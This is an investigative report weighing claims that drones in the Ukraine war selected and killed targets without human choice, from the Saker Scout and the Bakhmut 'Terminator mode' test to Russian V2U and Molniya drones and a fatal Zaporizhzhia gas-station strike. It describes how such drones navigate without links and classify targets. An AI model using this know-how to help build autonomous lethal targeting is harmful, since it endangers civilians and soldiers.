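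The ministry and the developers may both have been right, since they could have been describing two settings of the same drone. "Confirmed" here means that the drone's developers vouched for the claim. Their company, also called Saker, had started out making AI for small businesses and now had an interest in promoting the drone.

No one had confirmed a casualty either. According to The Decoder, the drone attacked objects such as tanks, not people, though an explosion could kill anyone inside. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* says it is almost certain that Russian soldiers were dying this way without a direct human command, but calls the claim "somewhat spurious" because artillery shells also kill people whom no one individually selected.

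The comparison with artillery is only partly right, because a gunner chooses where a shell lands, though not which soldiers it kills. If the developers' account is correct, the Saker Scout's software chose the target, and the tank's crew would have died because of that choice. That would meet this report's definition of an autonomous weapon. But the claim does not identify a specific tank and date that someone could check.

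### Bumblebee

The claim about the Bumblebee, an attack quadcopter, is much more thoroughly reported but weaker on target selection. C. J. Chivers spent 18 months visiting Ukrainian front lines, workshops and test ranges for an investigation that covered the Bumblebee among other weapons. The New York Times Magazine published it around the start of 2026. According to the defence publisher Janes, the drone's maker is now called Perennial Autonomy and was formerly Project Eagle, founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. DroneXL (2026) reports in its summary of the investigation that in January 2025 an "autonomous" Bumblebee attack stopped a Russian supply truck driving behind the front.

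"Autonomous" here seems to mean last-mile guidance. A sales pamphlet that Chivers obtained advertises software that highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilot notices them. It also advertises a direct-hit rate above 70 per cent when the drone steers itself through the final approach. But Schmidt's engineers told the Ukrainians that a person has to designate the target before a Bumblebee attacks. If that held in January 2025, a person selected the truck. DroneXL's summary doesn't mention what happened to the driver.

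Russian specialists who examined a downed Bumblebee that April were more impressed. Their report described it as capable of "operating in total radio silence" and of flying complex routes without a human pilot. They may have been right about how it could fly, but wreckage is better evidence of a drone's capabilities than of what its operators let it do. The same is true of Russian drones examined by Ukrainians.

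Chivers also described quadcopters that came closer to full autonomy. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company whose founder asked not to be named, had built them to attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. The software could pick a target and the pilot could call off the attack, but if communications failed, the drone could keep hunting on its own. Chivers wrote that it was unclear whether this had happened yet.

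### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones two years earlier, setting them to destroy anything in a given area. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker and technology supplier, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports Kokhanovskyy's account that the Ukrainians sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the east of the country, in a setting called "Terminator mode". He said the drones then searched for targets and attacked them by themselves: "Everything it sees will be killed." They had no live link, so nobody could watch their video or call them back.

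That cannot be literally true, because the drones would then have attacked any object, including trees. The software must have been set to detect certain kinds of object, presumably vehicles and people, but the published accounts do not list them or give the size of the area. If "person" was one of the classes, the drones would probably have attacked a civilian as readily as a soldier. Some residents were still living in Chasiv Yar in mid-2024.

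Even so, Kokhanovskyy's statement is far more specific than the UN panel's two paragraphs on Libya. He said these drones flew this mission without a live link, chose what to hit, and killed people.

The evidence for the killing is weaker. No camera recorded the strikes, according to SOFX, a news site on special operations. The Ukrainians flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Other weapons were in use on that stretch of the front, and from the air a burnt-out truck looks much the same whether an autonomous drone, a piloted drone or a shell destroyed it. Pictures from just before the launch would help a great deal, since they could show the truck intact and the men alive, but nobody has published any pictures from before the launch or after the strikes.

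Even if the quadcopters did kill the soldiers, the software may have selected the truck rather than a person if the men were sitting in it, much as the Saker Scout was supposed to do. The software's target selection would still have caused their deaths, but the test would not show that it had picked out people by their appearance. One truck and two men account for only a few of the ten drones. What the others hit, if anything, is unknown.

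The date is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test in about mid-2024, which fits "two years ago". The Ukrainian outlet Komersant, in *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, also writes "about two years ago", but places the tests during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which took place in 2023. It also refers to "key tests", while other accounts describe a single mission. These discrepancies may be errors in retelling. An official record or a named unit could resolve them.

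Small Wars Journal says autonomous attacks in general can be hard to verify, because a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, which are the usual means of checking an attack. The only public evidence for the Bakhmut test is one man's account, given two years later.

### The supplier's interest and Ukraine's rules

Kokhanovskyy had reasons to tell this story. He believes Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous targeting. He also sells drones, and his claim that "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" could help him sell them. An earlier item in Small Wars Journal, from 12 June, reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step.

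On the other hand, he was describing something his own country's rules forbid, at an event its embassy was hosting, and people do not usually invent such things about their own side. But other officials there indicated that the government was talking to defence companies about loosening the rules, so the disclosure may have been less awkward for Kyiv than it looks.

Other outlets differed widely in how they presented his claim. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) uses the German "soll" in its headline to mark the statement as someone else's allegation, and the German broadcaster's summary attributes the claim to an arms producer. The Tom's Hardware headline states as fact that Ukraine used the drones to kill Russian soldiers, and cites its source, a senior figure in the defence industry, only at the end.

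Other developers' statements make the test plausible. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads a Ukrainian company that makes AI for drones, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy would already be feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was still far off. A single test with ten drones is consistent with that view. The test may also have gone badly. An academic told New Scientist that it must have shown the military advantage of keeping humans in the loop. A poor result would explain why the Ukrainians apparently did not repeat the test, but so would legal caution.

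Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine has no drones in service that select and attack targets without a person. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence stated that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike" in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, an announcement of trials of guidance modules for hitting moving ground targets. The ministry also reported there that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of that year. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* broadly supports the ministry, concluding that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently, though this does not rule out an exception near Bakhmut.

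Exactly what the rules prohibit is less clear. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which is more plausible than Small Wars Journal's account that Ukraine bans the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. The Small Wars Journal account cannot be quite right, because last-mile guidance is AI in the final stage, and DroneXL reports that one Ukrainian company alone has supplied the front with more than 50,000 modules for it. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Small Wars Journal cites the text of a rule.

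Ukrainian officials have also boasted of drones that would seem to break it. On 29 May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced the first combat use of a "mother drone". It could carry two AI-guided attack drones up to 300 kilometres, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s AI-powered ‘mother drone’ sees first combat use, minister says*. A report by the state news agency Ukrinform, *Ukraine deploys AI-powered 'mother drone' for first time*, includes the sentence "The AI independently detects and selects targets." Read literally, that describes an autonomous weapon in combat a year before Kokhanovskyy spoke, but it may equally be a press officer's loose wording for software that proposes targets to a pilot. Four days after Fedorov's announcement, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, published a review of both sides' efforts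 titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

### What the new first implied about Libya

New Scientist stated in a June 2026 headline that fully autonomous drones had killed human soldiers "for the first time". The magazine had helped start the Libyan story in 2021 and had reported the first confirmed use of a killer robot in Ukraine in 2023.

The three claims could all be true, because a possible attack, a use without known casualties and a killing are different events, and each could be the first of its kind. But the latest headline contradicts the view that Kargu-2s killed Haftar's soldiers on their own in 2020. By 2026 the magazine was evidently treating the Libyan killing as unproven, and several other publications did the same without comment.

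In five years, no one had refuted the Libyan claim or added a victim, a video or a witness to support it. Libya dropped off the list when a source came forward who did describe deaths.

The new claim is more explicit than the panel's, but it is no easier for outsiders to check, and its source had a product to sell.

Small Wars Journal wrote in August 2026 that the Bakhmut test, if confirmed, would be the first "publicly reported" case of such weapons attacking people in battle. But in 2021 newspapers around the world reported a disputed case from Libya. SOFX's phrase, the first "publicly acknowledged" case, is more defensible, because the Kargu-2's manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, whereas a Ukrainian supplier openly described his own side letting drones select and kill people.

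All of the reported dead near Bakhmut were soldiers, so Kokhanovskyy's account does not contradict the claim about civilians. If true, it does rule out the broader claim that the Zaporizhzhia strike was the first time an AI-guided weapon had killed anyone without a human choosing the target.

### Fedorov's account of tests in Crimea

Later in June 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, told the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN that the next step was still to come: drone autonomy, "when cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He may have meant mass use, in which case a single test in 2024 would not contradict him.

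President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov in mid-July (Thomas, 2026, *Ukraine's Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov dismissed*). Fedorov then gave The New York Times an interview, published on 31 July. According to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he predicted that systems able to attack independently would be the next stage of the war and would eventually lead to battles between autonomous drones. He wanted robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible, to save soldiers' lives.

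He also said that Ukraine, too, had tested an entirely autonomous system. The Times held this back until its August report on the Zaporizhzhia strike, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The Russian exile news outlet Meduza, summarising the Times in *NYT* (2026), says the tests are still going on in Crimea, the peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. The software there selects targets independently. As of 24 August, nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks.

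Fedorov is a better source than Kokhanovskyy in one respect, since he had run the ministry until a few weeks earlier and was not selling a drone. His account also makes the Bakhmut story somewhat easier to believe, because it shows official policy did not stop Ukraine from testing such weapons. But the published summaries do not give the type of drone, the number of flights or the targets hit.

The absence of reported deaths is weak evidence that nobody died. About two million people live in Crimea, and Ukrainian investigators cannot visit the sites. Russian officials there report casualties from drone attacks, but they could not easily know that software had selected a particular target, and Ukraine would have little reason to tell them. If one of these tests killed a civilian before 6 July, the three people in Zaporizhzhia were not the first civilians to die this way. That would not contradict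 Bondar's claim, which she limited to Russian drones.

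## Russian drones from 2022 to early 2026 and the reported attack on a market

Claims that Russian drones choose their own targets go back to the first weeks of the full-scale invasion. In March 2022, photographs from Kyiv showed a downed KUB, a small Russian loitering munition. Its maker, ZALA Aero, had advertised software that could recognise objects by type. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article on Libya had contributed to the 2021 headlines, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Russia might have used a killer robot in Ukraine.

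The evidence in this case was weaker than in the Libyan one. A wrecked drone in a street shows that someone launched it, but not how it would have found its target. The Kalashnikov group, which is linked to ZALA, unveiled the KUB in 2019 and said it flies to coordinates that an operator types in or takes from a camera image. When the drone is used that way, the operator selects the target. The 2022 reports did not link any death to a choice made by the software.

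### The Lancet

ZALA also makes the Lancet, a loitering munition that Russia uses heavily. Its makers presented it in 2019 as able to find and hit a target by itself, and commentators often repeated this claim after the invasion.

Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS report published in April, reports that a Lancet's crew selects its target from video that a reconnaissance drone sends to their ground station. The crew then sends the target's coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One Lancet operator told an interviewer that during the final approach he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA puts on civilian drones to spot faults in energy infrastructure. By the operator's account, Ira provides last-mile guidance to a target he has already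 chosen.

ZALA also credited the Lancet with hitting a Magura V7, a fast Ukrainian naval drone that reportedly carried anti-aircraft missiles. Bondar counts such strikes among the signs that AI was playing a larger role once an attack had begun. But Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS they doubted that software had flown the final approach in this case, because the manoeuvres in the video looked more like those of a human pilot.

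The specialists' doubt concerns a single strike, which they judged from footage, so it doesn't show that software never steers a Lancet. Even if they had found that software steered this one, a person could still have chosen the boat as the target. The Magura has no crew, so the strike could not have killed anyone on board.

### The V2U's computer and camera

Russia's use of the V2U attack drone is a much more serious challenge to the claim that the Zaporizhzhia strike was the first documented autonomous killing of civilians. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR or GUR) traced the drone to a "Tanker Day" exhibition in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Its first known combat use was in February 2025, in the Sumy region of north-eastern Ukraine.

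It is a small propeller-driven aircraft, launched from a catapult, with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Estimates of its range run from 40 to 80 kilometres, and a petrol-engined version can fly at least 100. The airframe is crude, but the onboard computer is unusual. It is a Jetson Orin, a small commercial module from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software in flight.

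The V2U can navigate by satellite, but it carries only one GPS module. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that HUR took this as a sign that the drone's designers no longer relied on satellites, whose signals Ukraine jams. HUR also thought that the computer probably compares the camera's view with pictures of the ground stored on board. A laser pointing downwards measures the drone's height. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* explains that such a laser can also serve as a navigation backup, because the computer can match the rise and fall of the ground against a stored map as the drone flies low and level.

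These methods need no signal from an operator, but they do not select targets. A drone could carry a Jetson just to match pictures of the ground, so the one in the wreckage does not establish that the drone could select its own target.

HUR also said that the V2U can use AI to search for and select targets. The parts HUR listed show that the drone could run such software, but not what its software was programmed to do.

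Bondar writes that the V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a publicly available program for finding objects in images. It draws boxes around the objects it detects in a video frame and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. To use it in a weapon, a developer has to add rules about which labels count as targets, how high the score must be, and which box to attack when there are several. Bondar also writes that the V2U's recognition relies on contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is hard to reconcile with the use of YOLOv5, a program designed to sort objects into classes.

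The list of objects that the V2U's software was trained to recognise would be better evidence of the danger to civilians than any of the drone's components. The standard version of YOLOv5 recognises eighty classes of everyday object, including people, cars, buses and trucks but not tanks, so the V2U's developers would have had to train it further to recognise most military equipment. Euromaidan Press reports that the drone looks for tanks, artillery, rocket launchers and air defences, but gives little indication of how anyone knows this. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says it is unclear what the developers trained the software to attack. It points out that armoured vehicles are easy to tell from anything else on a road, but that both armies also move soldiers in civilian cars and vans. Software could hardly tell these from vehicles carrying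 civilians unless it saw people in uniform get in.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify a target, and usually some communication with that operator. The V2U still had the equipment for such communication at that time.

### Thirty to fifty flights a day

Most of what outsiders know about how Russia used the V2U comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash". He works closely with the Ukrainian military and has inspected recovered drones. According to Calibre Defence, he wrote on 16 May 2025 that the Russians were flying 30 to 50 V2Us a day in three areas of the front. He assumed they were using the flights to train the drone's AI.

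A drone that explodes cannot bring back its images, so training would work only if the Russians recovered some of the drones or received images during the flight, as Calibre Defence observes. The V2Us of that spring could send images over Ukraine's own phone network, because they contained a 4G (LTE) router and a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. HUR reported that a pilot could also steer the drone by video over this connection. If Beskrestnov was right about the training, many of these drones probably had a working live link, and someone may have been watching the video.

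At that rate, Russia would have launched between 900 and 1,500 V2Us in a month, but public accounts describe only a few of their attacks. If software chose the target in even a small share of the others, it could have killed civilians more than a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike without anyone recording its role. Investigating a single explosion cannot rule this out, so any claim about the first autonomous killing of civilians should be limited to documented cases.

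### The version without a modem

By September 2025, Ukrainians had found at least three V2U drones without an LTE modem, Beskrestnov announced, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. He published a photograph of the place under the top cover where the modem used to be. He said the drone now had no communication channel for Ukrainian jammers to suppress.

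Bondar dates the change slightly later. She writes that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. The two accounts are compatible, since Beskrestnov's three drones may have been the earliest finds of the new type. Ukrainian media reported his statement from 23 September, so the first versions without a modem had reached Ukraine by then.

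This is far better evidence than anything from Libya. A V2U without a receiver has to either fly to a point that someone chose before launch or find its own target. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, and the qualification seems right. Russian engineers fitted the drone with a computer capable of recognition, and Ukrainian intelligence believed they used it for that purpose. But the missing receiver doesn't show whether a particular drone was flying to a preset point or finding its own target.

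A reconnaissance version had appeared by August 2025. It carried extra batteries in place of a warhead and landed by parachute. Beskrestnov said in Ukrainska Pravda's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025) that the most important question for him was how the reconnaissance and attack drones worked together. In one possible arrangement, the reconnaissance drone lands, an officer chooses a target from its pictures, and the crew loads the location into an attack drone that needs no link to reach it. That would work against a bridge or a depot, but not against a moving truck or a crowd that had gathered since the pictures were taken.

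### Which market, and when

In the same September statement, Beskrestnov said that a V2U could now fly alone along a road or railway and look for something to attack. He added that there had already been cases in which "a drone attacked a crowd of people in a market". He mentioned no place, date or victims.

The two remarks don't establish that a drone without a modem attacked the market, though they may give that impression when read together. "Already" refers to something earlier, and Beskrestnov had described an attack of this kind in the spring.

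Calibre Defence dates that description to 24 May 2025. By Beskrestnov's account, seven V2Us formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a small settlement in the Kharkiv region, and then dived towards vehicles and people. Long War Journal adds that the vehicles were near a branch of Nova Poshta, a private parcel company, and that the people were at a nearby market. It calls the event "strikes", while Calibre Defence calls it "an attempted strike", so it is uncertain whether the drones hit what they dived at.

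A later attack on the same settlement also fits. On the evening of 22 July 2025, drones hit the market in Velykyi Burluk and burned about 500 square metres of shops and stalls, according to the emergency service (Balachuk, 2025, *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones*). The attack also damaged a post office, according to UNN's *Russian drones attacked a market in Kharkiv region*. The emergency service called it "a drone strike" and did not name the V2U. The market is also less likely to have been crowded in the evening.

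The May attack is the better match because Beskrestnov had linked it to the V2U and mentioned people at a market. But in September he spoke of "cases" and "a drone", which is an odd way to describe a single attack by seven drones. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have known of another incident.

Whichever attack Beskrestnov meant, the drones probably carried modems through which a person could have steered them. V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, and the first known examples without one were found about two months after the July fire. An attack between late July and his statement in September might have involved the newer version without a modem, but no place or date for such an attack has emerged.

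### Whether anyone was killed or hurt

Neither Long War Journal nor Calibre Defence mentions deaths or injuries in the May attack. The daily casualty lists from Oleh Syniehubov, head of the regional administration, provide a partial check.

His figures in Ukrinform's *Enemy drone and glide bomb attack causes damage in Kharkiv region*, which apparently cover 22 May, include one wounded man, in Pechenihy. Russian drones hit Velykyi Burluk that day, but Ukrinform's *Russian Shahed drone attack destroys enterprise and administrative building in Velykyi Burluk* attributes the strike to Shaheds, which are much larger than V2Us, and quotes the emergency service as saying there were no casualties. For 23 May, Ukrinform's *Four killed, seven injured in Kharkiv region due to Russian shelling* places the dead and injured in Kupiansk, Chuhuiv, Staryi Saltiv and Vilkhuvatka. For 25 May, Ukrinform's *Russian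 drone strikes in Kharkiv region leave two dead, three injured* places them all in Kupiansk.

So the governor recorded no victim in Velykyi Burluk on any of those three days. If the attack took place on 24 May, the day of Beskrestnov's post, these lists do not cover it. They also give little information about the type of drone. The list for 23 May includes nine drones that officials had not yet identified. That day, a 78-year-old woman died in Vilkhuvatka, a village in the same part of the region. Nothing connects her death with a V2U, but the list does not rule one out.

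Petrenko (2025), in *Large-scale fire starts in Kharkiv Oblast due to Russian attack*, reported on 3 May that an earlier attack on the centre of Velykyi Burluk had injured two civilians, women aged 86 and 72. The report came three weeks before Beskrestnov's post, and the attack has no known connection with the V2U. The only reported victim of the July fire was a woman who suffered an acute stress reaction.

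Two later publications do not fill the gap, though they may seem to. One is Bondar's report, whose summary states that Russia continued to develop its use of the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". In military usage, casualties include the wounded as well as the dead, so the phrase does not by itself mean that anyone died. The report's case study of the V2U does not substantiate the phrase. It describes only one incident with civilians, an attack by seven drones in May 2025, evidently the one at Velykyi Burluk, and gives no number of people killed or injured there.

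This reading also helps explain how Bondar could, four months later, call the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented killing of civilians. That would contradict her April report only if the report had documented deaths.

The other publication is an entry in a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its title, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, presents the autonomous attack as fact. The entry lists "death" and "injury" among the harms but does not name or count any victims. Software generated its summary and reasoning from six Ukrainian news items about Beskrestnov's announcement, published between 23 and 27 September 2025. The software's notes on one item include the statement that an attack on people at a market "implies injury or harm", which is a guess based on what usually happens when a drone attacks a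 crowd.

In June, the OECD's software had given the V2U the same two labels in the entry *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine*, because Russia was using the drone in a war. The label "death" is therefore very weak evidence about the market attack. The June entry also summarised a Kyiv Post article as stating that current drones do not use AI for control, which would undercut the rest of the entry.

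### Who chose the people at the market

Beskrestnov said that the drones apparently noticed the vehicles and the people and decided to attack them. A witness on the ground can see seven drones circle and dive but cannot tell whether software or a person picked the market.

The circling is the best reason to think that software was controlling the drones, because seven pilots would find it hard to hold seven small aircraft in a ring over a mobile-phone connection. The drones' wings were painted in different colours, which Beskrestnov thought they used to recognise one another. Bondar considers this plausible but says that nobody can confirm the purpose of the paint. She describes groups of six or seven flying at staggered heights so that each stays in view of the others, and scattering and regrouping when air defences shoot one down.

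But as with the Israeli swarm in Gaza, coordination does not show who selected the target. A person watching one drone's video could have marked the market, and the other drones could have followed that one.

Bondar's version of the incident goes further than either English summary of Beskrestnov's post. She writes that the seven drones left a preplanned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians. If that is true, the software chose even the place to attack, a larger role than in Zaporizhzhia, where, according to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a particular gas station. But establishing that the drones left their mission would require knowing the original plan, from data in a recovered drone or from an intercepted order, and Bondar cites neither. For the incident, she links to a Ukrainian news site and a YouTube video.

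How much the software mattered depends on where the Russians had aimed the drones. If the target was a military position some kilometres away, the people at the market were in danger only because of what the software did. If operators had sent the drones to attack Velykyi Burluk, a piloted drone might well have attacked the same cluster of cars. Russian forces hit an administrative building there with Shaheds that week and burned the market two months later, so civilian parts of the settlement were at risk even without a faulty image classifier.

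The people were probably civilians, but this is not certain. John Hardie, who wrote the Long War Journal article, used the word "assuming" when he described the targets as civilian. Soldiers may collect parcels and buy food in a town near the front, and they often drive ordinary cars. Hardie offered two explanations that would apply if the drones did choose the targets themselves. The software may have been unable to tell civilian from military vehicles, or its developers may have told it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because Ukrainian troops use them. In the second case, the software would have worked as intended, and months before the attack a person would have made the decision that endangered the market.

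The accounts of the market attack all seem to go back to Beskrestnov, who described it in a post. Two English-language articles, a CSIS report, six Ukrainian news items and an OECD entry also mention such an attack. Beskrestnov is well informed and has handled more of these drones than almost anyone outside Russia, but he is on the Ukrainian side of the war. CSIS is independent of both armies, and Bondar checked Russian sources against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts, but her report does not mention an examination of the drones from this attack.

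Such an examination may have been possible, because at least some wreckage probably reached Beskrestnov. Calibre Defence reports that one of the seven drones had coloured markings on its wings, and he published photographs of painted wings. If anyone kept the drone's storage, it might still hold the planned route and the software's list of target classes.

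## The strike of 6 July 2026 and how the drone chose its target

The date of the attack on the market in Velykyi Burluk is uncertain, and no victims are known. Within hours of the strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials published its date and location and reported the first deaths. The New York Times connected those deaths with AI seven weeks later.

### Monday, 6 July

Russian drones began attacking gas stations in Zaporizhzhia that morning. At 09:57 Соцкова, in *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя*, reported three people wounded, citing Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration. УНН's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* reported that the drones had attacked more than one station and that a single strike had injured all three people. Ракурс's *Армия РФ с самого утра атакует АЗС в Запорожье* reported that by 16:24 one woman was dead, ten people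 were wounded, and the attacks were continuing.

In the evening the emergency service reported two dead, a woman of 18 and a man of 41, and nine injured. The injured were five women, three men and an eight-year-old boy, and five of the nine were in hospital, according to Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. The afternoon and evening counts both total eleven people, so the man was probably among the ten reported wounded in the afternoon.

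The woman was Tetiana Bubynets, a second-year student of accounting and taxation at Zaporizhzhia National University. She worked while studying, and she danced. *У неї було багато планів* (Лютіков, 2026) quotes a tribute from the university saying she had "many plans". Kramer's Times account describes her running from the drone. She died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil. Officials first gave her age as 18, but later reports give it as 19.

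The 41-year-old man was Oleksiy Svirin. The third victim, Roman Karpiy, 48, was not among the dead counted that evening. He was probably one of the three injured men and died later.

The hour of the fatal strike is less certain. The emergency service called it a morning attack, but prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* puts it in the afternoon. The rise from three casualties to eleven could reflect either a slow count after one explosion or a second, worse strike later in the day. The difference matters because drones attacked several stations, and wreckage from one doesn't show what caused the deaths at another. According to Kramer, Ukraine's forensic team examined debris from the fatal strike and others in the city, so it presumably knew which debris came from the fatal strike.

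The accounts also differ slightly on where the drone exploded. Ivan Fedorov said in July that it had hit the grounds of the gas station and damaged cars there. In Kramer's account, it crashed into a wall on its way to the station and sprayed shrapnel. Both can be true if the wall stood at the edge of the grounds.

### How people described it in July

The early reports do not mention AI or name the drone's model. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* calls it a "kamikaze drone", and other outlets called it an attack drone or a suicide drone. These terms fit almost any drone that explodes on its target, whether or not a pilot flies it.

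The attack did not stand out at the time. Overnight Russia had launched 68 missiles and 351 drones at Ukraine, and УНН was already reporting ten dead in Kyiv. In Zaporizhzhia, guided bombs had killed a person at a factory on 3 July, and drones had killed a worker at a parcel office the same evening. Russia had also attacked gas stations before. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) lists them among the places hit in south-eastern Ukraine on 1 July. KP.UA's headline on the afternoon of the strike was *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* ("Russia again attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia"). On 9 July an attack on a gas station in the city killed one person and wounded three, according to *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026).

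Ukrainian outlets reported two of the three deaths on the day of the strike and named Bubynets on 7 July. Kramer wrote in August that the deaths had "not been previously reported", but that is true only of their link to self-targeting AI.

The existence of such drones was already public. An adviser to President Zelenskyy had written on social media that Russia was testing AI that selects its own targets. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) used a picture of an AI-equipped Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia. Euromaidan Press seems to have put the picture online in July. But nobody had publicly connected one of these drones to people who had died.

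### Tests on a city

According to the Ukrainian side, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Meduza reports that the drones came in large waves, and that before 6 July Ukrainians had found wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six.

The V2Us over Velykyi Burluk reportedly circled together before they dived, but the published accounts of the July group describe no such coordination. Six drones launched a few seconds apart towards the same district would look like a group even if they weren't coordinating.

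Local air defence officials told Kramer that the Russians were aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and at military recruitment centres. Kramer adds that the reason for choosing such targets is unclear. The Russians may have chosen gas stations because they are convenient for a test. Gas stations don't move, they appear on public maps, and their equipment looks much the same everywhere. A drone without a live link can't transmit whether it hit anything, but the Russians could find out from local news, which covers a burning gas station within hours. This is a guess, and they may simply have wanted to destroy fuel.

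The two kinds of target probably required different software. Propane tanks look similar, so a program can be trained to recognise ones that were not in its training images. A recruitment centre usually looks like any other office building, so a drone would need a picture or the position of that particular building. In that case a person has chosen the target, and the drone only has to find it. Software may therefore not have selected the target in some of the flights that Ukrainian officials count as tests of autonomous drones.

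The word "test" also comes from the Ukrainians. No published Russian statement describes a trial in Zaporizhzhia, and the drones carried live warheads into an inhabited city. It is not known how many of the summer's strikes on gas stations were part of the tests. The fatal attack of 9 July may have been another test, or it may have used an ordinary weapon.

### The Molniya before the summer

The Molniya ("lightning") is an unlikely aircraft for this kind of experiment, since volunteers and civilian engineers designed it in garage workshops, using foam, plywood and parts from ordinary shops. It was first reported at the front in May 2024. The Russian government then paid for mass production, supervised by a company called Sudoplatov. The drone initially cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet, according to Bondar's CSIS report of April 2026. The first model carried a few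 kilograms for 30 to 40 kilometres, and a twin-engined successor can fly up to 80 kilometres. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined model and 400 Lancets.

Mass-produced Molniyas already had last-mile guidance by then, in which software took over only after a pilot had locked on to a target. Bondar stresses that this software did not classify objects. It followed a patch of the image that contrasted with its surroundings and moved relative to them, so the drone would attack a cow if the pilot locked on to one.

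A Molniya of that kind could not have found a propane tank by itself. Its software had no category for propane tanks, and one of the two cues it relied on was movement, which a tank lacks. It could have held its course towards a tank only after a pilot had selected one.

If the Ukrainian findings are right, the drones from the Zaporizhzhia tests differ in three ways. They had no antenna, so no pilot could lock on to a target. They carried a Jetson Orin, the small Nvidia computer also found in the V2U, and their software had been trained to recognise categories of object. The drones appear to combine a V2U's equipment with a cheaper airframe, though no source has established that the same engineers built both. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, about as much as an entire early Molniya, but the drone is still far cheaper than a Lancet.

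### From the launch to the wall

Before the drone chose its target, operators programmed it to fly to one particular gas station, according to the drone experts and officials whom Kramer interviewed. Someone had decided weeks or months earlier what it should look for there. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". This presumably means that the software was trained on computer-generated scenes, which can show a tank from every angle and in any light without anyone photographing it.

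After launch, the drone used stored images of the ground to stay on course, a step that does not involve selecting a target. Ukrainian officials said they found these images on the computer, which was not encrypted. Ukrainian intelligence thought the V2U probably navigated the same way.

Close to the station, the software also had to search the camera's view for targets. The officials said that code on the computer revealed which types of target the drone had been trained to attack, and they gave propane tanks as an example. On other Molniyas, a pilot chooses the target. The software's choice was small, but nobody at the Russian end could know which tank the drone would hit, or whether it would hit a tank at all. If several were in view, the software needed a rule for selecting one, such as the nearest or the one with the highest confidence score. Ukraine has not published that rule or the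 full list of target types.

The drone should have finished by diving at the tank and exploding against it. But it failed to get around a building near the gas station, according to The Insider, and exploded there.

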